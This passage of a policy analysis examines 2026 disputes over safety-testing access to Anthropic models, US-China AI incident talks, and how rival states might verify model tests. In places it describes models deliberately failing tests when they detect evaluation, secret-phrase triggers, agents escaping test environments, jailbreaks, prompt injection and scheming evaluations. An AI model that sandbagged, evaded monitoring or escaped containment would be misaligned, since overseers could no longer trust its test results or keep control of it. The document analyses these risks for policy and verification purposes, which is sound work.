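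All of these sources are anonymous, and the White House declined to comment. Still, their account explains why officials chose a tool aimed at foreigners, which the jailbreak does not. Officials were worried about how well Anthropic had protected the model and also about where it had gone. The second worry centred on an ally's company, so friendly countries could not expect an automatic exemption.

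### Objections and the lifting of the controls

Anthropic complied but argued that no developer could release anything if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process with clear rules. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, reported similar opposition from security specialists. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, reported that more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter citing international competition and the need to patch networks. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

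In the House of Lords, one peer called Britain's dependence on American companies a critical vulnerability. Another saw no "sinister or hidden agenda" and noted that American companies had also lost access to the models. A third said UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards before launch, some of which might yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this and repeated that the institute had tested both models. The third peer wanted a law that would let UK AISI delay a launch. Such a law might have kept Fable 5 off the British market in June, but it could not have forced the US government to give British testers access.

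The US government lifted the export controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American institutions benefited, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned more slowly for foreigners. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners.

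In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't mention a British test of the new safeguards. UK AISI had seen the models before release, so in June it mainly stood to lose the chance to check them again with the new filter.

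Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It offered staff to work with government evaluators, computing power for the evaluators' research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic did not mention allied testing institutes in any of these promises. The controls therefore disrupted the exchange of safety information for 18 days, then left the US part of that exchange stronger than before.

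### Whether the Pentagon dispute caused the controls

Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, raised the suspicion within days that the controls were meant to punish the company, and it is a reasonable one. The Washington Post's sources said that officials from the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had pushed for the controls while others in the administration urged caution. They said the White House's trust in Anthropic was already fragile, and one official said the episode had united colleagues against a common enemy after they had been fighting over Mythos. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

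None of these accounts mentions Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The conditions for lifting the controls did not concern permitted uses either. An official told the Post that the administration wanted a full account of who had received Mythos and stronger protections on Fable 5. Anthropic met the second demand with a new filter. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That phrase is vague enough to include permitted uses, but the commitments Anthropic published included no change to its usage policy. Harris and Cho describe both the Pentagon dispute and the controls in their briefing for Congress but do not claim that one led to the other.

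The government's wish to control early access to strong cyber models did not depend on the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June a second company announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The Pentagon had not designated that company a supply chain risk, as it had only Anthropic. Parts of the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, also lost access to Mythos 5 under the controls, so it seems unlikely that the controls were a way for the Pentagon to pursue a grievance.

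The government sent the second company a request before its launch, but sent Anthropic an order three days after its own. Officials who trusted Anthropic might have telephoned first and given it a week to fix the problem. The Pentagon dispute could have contributed to that lack of trust, but the surprise about the 50 extra recipients would have done so too. There was also less time for discussion because the model was already in public use. The dispute probably made the government harsher, but it does not explain why the government acted.

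### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Britain's next loss of access began in early September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said in its announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models.

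UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter published in September. In it, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The letter is the firmest evidence in this episode because it is a written statement from the body that lost access. It also suggests that Anthropic had not singled Britain out. It is unclear from the letter whether Anthropic chose the restriction or the government asked for it.

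In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong asks why UK AISI could test Mythos 5 but not its successor, Mythos 5.1, when both were restricted to American organisations. The timing of the restrictions partly explains the difference. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its launch on 9 June, and the government did not restrict that model to approved American partners until 26 June. Mythos 5.1 was already limited to American organisations when it launched.

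UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Cabinet Office cited this as proof that the institute still had the industry's confidence. The testing does show that there was no general ban on sharing with Britain in early September, or at least none that OpenAI was following.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute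 tests*.

The American official's reasons were that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. British testers had worked on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Astra before release, so the claim can be true only if US officials had finished with each of those models first.

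Some coverage made the request sound like a ban. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that UK AISI "won't be granted access" to the new models and connected the request with three released on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico had described an order of priority, with Americans first and partners afterwards. The difference may be small in practice, because a US review lasting until launch day would leave British testers no time before release.

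British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The government insisted it was working closely with Washington and both companies. It had reason to play the matter down, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries.

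### The reversal and what followed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying.

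Gemini 4 Argon belongs to Google, which was not one of the two companies that the White House had reportedly asked to hold back. Narayan did not list all the other models, so his announcement doesn't show that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or any other Anthropic model. When Bloomberg pressed him on how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

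Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote on 17 November that access had returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it measures how long the public knew about the request, not how long it was in force. The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 had begun at least two weeks earlier. They think UK AISI can no longer take early access for granted, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. They want it to work more on alternatives such as its open-source testing software and methods for verifying claims about AI systems. This would leave the institute less exposed if the US government changed its mind again, but software and research cannot replace examining a dangerous model before criminals get it.

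Disagreement over permitted uses is an even weaker explanation for the September request than for the June controls. The request covered OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" clause. None of the reports describes a dispute between Britain and the United States over how the models could be used, and the reversal did not depend on a change to any usage policy. Asking British testers to wait is also consistent with President Trump's June executive order, under which developers can give the US government a model before other partners.

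Politics may also have played a part. Burnham met Trump two days before the Politico report and was arguing for a single set of global standards, while Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". If the White House wanted to keep a foreign institute from taking the lead, that disagreement was about who should oversee AI and would have arisen even if everyone had agreed about surveillance and weapons.

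The strongest evidence that the Pentagon dispute had some influence is the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Astra. Within about a week, UK AISI tested Astra, the leading model of a company on good terms with the Pentagon, but did not test Mythos 5.1, the leading cyber model of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded. Anthropic had also just been through the June controls, in which one of the charges against it was the spread of Mythos to foreign recipients. The dispute may therefore have affected allied testing indirectly, by making Anthropic wary of sharing a model abroad without clear approval, even if nobody had told it not to. Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg, so this remains a guess.

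Neither episode, therefore, offers much support for the claim that disputes over permitted uses block the sharing of safety evaluations. But both expose a weakness in the case for keeping safety testing separate from those disputes. Even if Anthropic and UK AISI had promised each other to continue testing whatever they thought of military AI, the promise would not have protected testing on 12 June, because a third party controlled whether the model could leave the country. If Britain and the United States ever fall out over a use of AI, the US government could use the same means to cut off British testers within hours.

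### The European Union

The European Union is not confirmed to have obtained a restricted Mythos model, so there are no terms to compare with Britain's. UK AISI's letter implies that the EU did not have Mythos 5.1 in September, since no organisation outside the United States did. Whether it had Mythos 5 is less certain. When the controls ended, Anthropic spoke of widening access to international partners but did not name the EU or any EU institution among them. European officials could use Fable 5, the safeguarded version, once it returned worldwide on 1 July.

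Unlike Britain, the EU has some legal power to seek access, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. But the Act governs models on the European market, so it is of little help when a developer offers a model only to American organisations. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted in June that Brussels would see the shutdown as vindicating its plans for "AI sovereignty". The Commission had just proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to keep Europe's access to strategically important AI from depending on foreign states. European-built models might eventually give Europe that independence, but they would not let European testers examine Mythos.

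### British intelligence on suspected drug boats

Disagreement about lawful use appears to have stopped allies from sharing information in at least one case outside AI. CNN reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Britain had suspended intelligence sharing with the United States about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. Britain has territories in the region and had for years helped the US Coast Guard find such boats, so that the Coast Guard could stop them, detain the crews and seize the drugs. In September 2025 the US military began destroying suspected boats and killing people aboard. According to CNN's sources, British officials believed the strikes broke international law and did not want to be complicit in them.

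Neither government confirmed the suspension. The British government declined to discuss intelligence matters and stressed its close partnership with Washington. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, called the story false and said that nothing had impeded American operations. Those operations could have continued unimpeded despite a British pause, because the US military has other ways to find boats. The strikes and the legal argument over them are public, but the claims that Britain stopped sharing intelligence, and about why it did so, rest on anonymous accounts.

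If the accounts are accurate, the evidence for a causal link is much stronger here than in either AI episode. The reported reason for the pause was how the intelligence was being used, and the pause came soon after that use began. Britain reportedly withheld only information that could help the US military choose a target, and the wider intelligence partnership continued. Canada reportedly took a milder course. It kept working with the Coast Guard but told the Americans that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for strikes, a condition that intelligence services call a caveat.

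The suppliers' positions also differed. Britain objected to what the recipient was doing with British information, whereas the US government held back access in June and September without objecting to anything that British testers did. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that withheld a model from a government's testers because the same government might use it for surveillance, or a testing institute that kept a newly discovered software flaw from an ally likely to exploit it. Few safety results can lead directly to a strike, as a boat's location can, though a reduced-safeguard model that breaks into networks comes close.

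## What rival governments can share

Britain and the United States were allies when they quarrelled over drug boats. The United States and China trust each other much less, because each is preparing for a possible war with the other and suspects that talk of AI safety is a way to slow it down. In 2026 they nevertheless agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. If they can exchange anything useful, a dispute over permitted uses is not enough by itself to prevent sharing.

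### Two promises of human control

Both governments say that people must control weapons, but in terms open to wide interpretation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it allows weapons that senior officials have reviewed to select their own targets. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, according to the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

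China's December 2021 position paper on military AI calls for weapons to stay under human control and for the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The call for human control might exclude few weapons, judging by an earlier Chinese paper submitted to United Nations weapons talks in 2018. That paper described the autonomous weapons of concern as lethal, free of human control throughout a task, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to fit this description, so a weapon that can be switched off would fall outside it.

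The two governments also disagree about political uses. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". An American tester is likely to regard this requirement as censorship.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said American officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while China's government, in its own account, objected to American restrictions and pressure. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

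In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. It covers only one kind of decision, probably one that neither government wanted to give to a machine anyway, and it gives neither side a way to verify that the other is complying.

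The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had held a first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a separate channel for AI incidents.

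The two governments described the arrangement differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called it an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. According to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he was answering a reporter who had suggested that China wanted broad cooperation, including ethical rules, that the United States wanted only safety talks and warnings, and that the new arrangement looked more American. Guo did not respond to that directly. The reporter's description seems fair, and a narrow arrangement is probably easier to keep going, since two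 governments that disagree about surveillance can still agree to report a runaway program.

### What the incident channel would need

If an AI agent belonging to an American company escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack. American officials could quickly tell them that the company had lost control of the agent, which systems it was using and how to block it. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

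The White House has not said when the US-China channel for AI incidents will open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its big AI companies disclose serious incidents to it. Washington and Beijing would also need a common threshold for warning each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel.

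The threshold will be hard to agree on. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. China would hear about a break-in that hurt nobody under Triolo's threshold, but might not under Chan's. The lower threshold would give earlier warning, but it would require each government to admit more often that its companies had lost control of something.

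Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it. The victim could still use the channel to ask whether an intrusion was deliberate, but would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

Beijing suspended a military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore the hotline only in November 2023. UA.News' *美国和中国同意发展危机沟通机制*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says that practical contact through it has been limited since. This was a clear case of linkage, because Beijing closed the hotline in protest over a dispute the hotline had not caused. It could close an AI channel in the same way, most likely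 in a crisis, when a misread intrusion would be most dangerous. Defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 for the first session of a new working group on crisis communication. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go well beyond a hotline, because it would cover how each government judges risk before anything goes wrong. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. There is no public confirmation yet that the dialogue took place or that either side has shared a test method or result.

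Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If his account is accurate, the agreement would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to war in general.

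The evidence for the agreement is thin. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, carried in the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, so the presidents may well have agreed on something in conversation. But only Bessent's account includes this agreement, whereas both governments' accounts included the 2024 commitment.

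Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Someone would have to decide what counts as a "major" action and how much human involvement it requires. A loose reading would let an officer approve an operation and leave drones to choose several hundred targets by themselves, while a stricter one would require a person to confirm every strike. The Pentagon refused to let Anthropic keep a contractual limit on autonomous weapons, so it has probably not agreed to the stricter reading with Xi.

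Asked how the two countries could cooperate while racing each other, Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Consistent with this, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met. China objected to the rule, but the meeting went ahead. This is modest evidence that safety talks can continue despite a dispute over technology, at least while both presidents want a successful summit.

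### Tests that need no permission

American testers can examine many Chinese models without waiting for a dialogue, because the developers publish the weights. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, which NIST published in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, so the company could not substitute a version that behaved better.

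The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also ran security simulations in which it hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

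These security results are useful to both China and the United States. A Chinese hospital that uses a DeepSeek agent is as exposed to hidden instructions as an American one, and DeepSeek's engineers could use the results to improve their next model. Other testers can download the same weights and try to reproduce the results.

But CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Although American readers may reasonably want to know this, Chinese law may require some of those answers, and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a report in which compliance with Chinese law counts as a defect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then presented the whole evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which made it easy to dismiss the security findings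 as marketing for American companies. If CAISI wants Chinese developers to act on its results, it would do better to publish the security tests separately from the political ones.

Testing without permission has other limits. It covers only models that a developer has already released, and it cannot show what the Chinese army has done with its own copy. Chinese companies could also decide, for commercial reasons, to stop releasing their weights. Chinese testers cannot test the leading American models in the same way, because the developers of those models mostly keep the weights private. For unreleased and closed models, the two governments need some way to trust a test without handing over the model.

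### Trusting a result without receiving the model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names three difficulties with testing a model: making sure the tester has the right model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the test effective. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chip hardware that could act as a trusted third party, since there is no institution that both governments would trust with the job.

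Suppose American and Chinese officials each want to know whether an unreleased model from the other country can break into a simulated corporate network without human help.

**Agreeing the test.** The two sides first agree on the kind of task, the tools and time the model will have, the number of attempts, and the score that would count as dangerous. This settles what the result will mean, so neither side can dispute the rules after seeing the score. A developer that knows the exact tasks can train the model on them, so the testers can keep the tasks secret and hand over only a hash, a short string computed from the task file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. When the testers reveal the tasks afterwards, the developer can recompute the hash to check that nobody swapped them.

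If the tasks are secret, the developer cannot tell whether they are fair or whether the test program contains code to copy the model. Reviewers from both sides would have to inspect both in a closed room just before the run. Even a fair test leaves some doubt, because a model that succeeds at 3 per cent of such tasks would still fail all of them in a set of 100 about one time in 20, and an attacker can try more than 100 times.

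The developer computes a hash of the model's weights and code before the test. If an inspector later gets the same hash from the deployed system, the tested and deployed models are identical. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the tested model in this way with either the deployed model or the one that came out of training.

A matching hash does not prove that the developer has no better model elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the country's AI chips and how they had been used, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult even with a lot of access. The developer can also retrain the model after the test, which makes the old result weak evidence about the new version.

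A developer that submits the right model after training it to fail tests is even harder to catch. The model could do badly whenever it recognised a test and well when given a secret phrase. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Their hardware might be able to confirm that no such training took place, but it is hard to check a training run closely without exposing the developer's methods.

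To run the test, the developer loads the encrypted model and the testers load their encrypted tasks into a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data even from the machine's owner. The chip decrypts the model and tasks inside this environment, runs the test, and uses a private key to sign a record of what it ran. A valid signature shows that the agreed test ran on the agreed model.

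Anyone who extracts the signing key can sign a false record. Nvidia's AI chips already offer a form of this protection, but Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced state. According to Petrie and colleagues, as of April 2025 the protection did not cover models spread over several chips, as large models are, though Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. Chinese officials would also have to load their best model onto hardware designed in the United States, the country they most want to keep it from.

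Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Anyone could examine the second processor's design, and the device would erase its keys if someone opened the case. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security. Guards, cameras and inspectors could partly make up for this weakness, since Scher and Thiergart find that physical access can often replace missing technology. Two governments could more easily guard one room for a week than monitor every data centre in both countries.

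Only the agreed answer leaves the facility, perhaps just "above the threshold" or "below the threshold", and the signature shows that it came from that run. A test program designed to steal parts of the model could hide almost nothing in a single yes or no, but it could hide a good deal in a detailed report. A rival could still learn the model's strengths through repeated tests, so the agreement has to limit their number. It should also specify what happens if the machine stops partway through a test. Otherwise a government that expects a bad result can stop the machine and blame a fault.

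The hashes are ordinary technology, and diplomats could negotiate the rules now. The two major pieces still missing are hardware that both governments trust to withstand each other's intelligence services and a way to detect when a model fails a test on purpose. Scher and Thiergart add that evaluation is a young science, so even a perfectly secure test might measure the wrong thing.

The second gap matters less for some tests than for others. In a test of dangerous capability, the developer wants a low score and could get one by training the model to fail. In a test of whether safeguards resist misuse, the developer wants a high score, and making the model worse at recognising malicious requests would not produce one. The developer could still cheat by training the model on the questions, but keeping them secret largely prevents that. Misuse resistance is therefore the better subject for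 a first attempt. However, a one-word result would not help anyone repair a weak safeguard, so it would be a poor substitute for the close work that Anthropic did with the American and British institutes.

None of this would show whether either army was keeping the promise that Bessent described, because tests measure models and the promise concerns what officers do before an attack. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips inside drones might one day confirm which limits on behaviour their operators had programmed, but they see no easy way to stop an army from swapping the chips once a war begins. More realistically, their hardware might confirm that a civilian model runs only in known civilian data centres. A rival could check that purpose limitation, but only on machines that carried the hardware.

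### Whether the talks help the other side

Some analysts think Beijing gains more than Washington from these talks. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said the three summits of 2026 had served Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said China had won "additional strategic space" while the United States had gained nothing. On this view, a safety dialogue gives a rival respectability and time, and perhaps a look at how American officials test AI models.

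The worry about information has some basis. On 8 September three US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies may have acted with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Good tests for dangerous capabilities would be even more useful than these tokens to a developer trying to catch up.

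But Kuo and Wang were judging the summits as a whole, including Taiwan, trade and chips, so their criticism is of little use in deciding whether a warning system for AI incidents is a bad deal. A message that an agent has escaped, with the addresses it is using, gives a rival almost no information it could use to build AI systems. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

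The United States has also given up very little to get it. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). If he is right, a Chinese sceptic could reverse Kuo's complaint and say the talks lend respectability to an American effort to stay ahead.

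This reply works better for warnings than for test methods, since governments should still keep the questions for cyber and biological tests to themselves. It is also a weak answer to the charge that cooperation serves as cover, because Bessent's promise of human control lets both governments claim restraint when neither has had to change a weapon or a plan. The incident channel would be harder to fake, because a working one needs named staff, a threshold for reporting, and rules that require companies to report. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If the channel still has none of these by then, Kuo's description will be hard to dispute.

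## Joint testing between developers with different military policies

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in early summer 2025, around the time both were signing contracts with the Pentagon. By March 2026, OpenAI had accepted an "all lawful purposes" clause, and Anthropic was suing the government after refusing a similar one. If disagreement over military work damages cooperation between developers, the damage should be easiest to see between these two.

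### What each company found in the other's models

Each company ran its in-house tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic's researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's researchers tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their findings on 27 August 2025, and OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

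The testers had slightly more access than a paying customer. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic ran its tests with "some model-external safeguards disabled". These safeguards are filters around a model, so disabling them did not remove the refusals that OpenAI had trained into its models.

Anthropic mainly tested models' tendencies to flatter users (sycophancy), report wrongdoing to outsiders, try to keep themselves running, and help people who want to do harm. It also tested whether models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements and scheming, in which a model lies or deliberately underperforms.

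Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic published these results even though a competitor's model did better than its own, which is a good reason to believe them.

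In OpenAI's tests for false statements, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The testers measured scheming with 13 scenarios written by Apollo Research. Average rates were below 25 per cent across the models, and reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so these rates don't measure how often a model would deceive an ordinary customer.

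VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's argument that teams should compare findings because designing such scenarios involves so many choices that "no single research team" can explore them all. This also limits what can be concluded from the results, since the models might have ranked differently in another team's scenarios.

The exercise's more serious limit is that it covered only released models. Legal scholar Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees this as a possible shortcoming and wants cooperation that would catch problems earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the findings came out, so some of the results described models it was replacing.

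The two companies didn't need to agree about military work to do any of this, since both regard helping someone make illegal drugs as misuse. Agreement would be harder if the testers asked a model to build profiles of a thousand citizens from lawfully held records. Anthropic would probably count a helpful answer as a failure, but a government customer whose contract allows any lawful use might count a refusal as one. Developers could still test each other's models by leaving such requests out or reporting the results separately.

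### A quarrel over access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude after the joint tests but before the results were published. *Wired* reported on 1 August 2025 that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through Anthropic's programming interface. An Anthropic spokesman said OpenAI's engineers had also used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that companies commonly evaluate one another's models, and that the decision was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's interface.

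Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not explain to *Wired* how this would work. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later told TechCrunch that the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint tests. Both companies published their results four weeks after the quarrel became public.

This was separation in practice, during a dispute that mattered commercially to both companies. However, the line Anthropic drew is hard to enforce. According to *Wired*, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding and writing, and checking Claude's answers to harmful requests. An engineer can use a coding benchmark to judge risk or to set a target for the next product, and Anthropic can't tell which from the queries. Anthropic can also end the exception whenever it wants, unless the two companies have put it in a contract.

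A dispute over military work gives a developer less reason to cut off a rival than this one did, because a rival that accepts the Pentagon's terms takes nothing from Claude. The rival may still take Anthropic's customer, and Anthropic's staff may become less willing to help. It is unclear whether the companies have tested each other's models again since February 2026. A second exercise would be much better evidence than the first, which took place before the military dispute.

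### How rivals responded to the designation

Although OpenAI had gained from Anthropic's exclusion, it said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that it had told officials this. Microsoft, which competes with Anthropic but also sells its models, filed a brief asking Judge Lin to suspend the designation. Some OpenAI and Google employees also backed Anthropic in court, but not on behalf of their employers.

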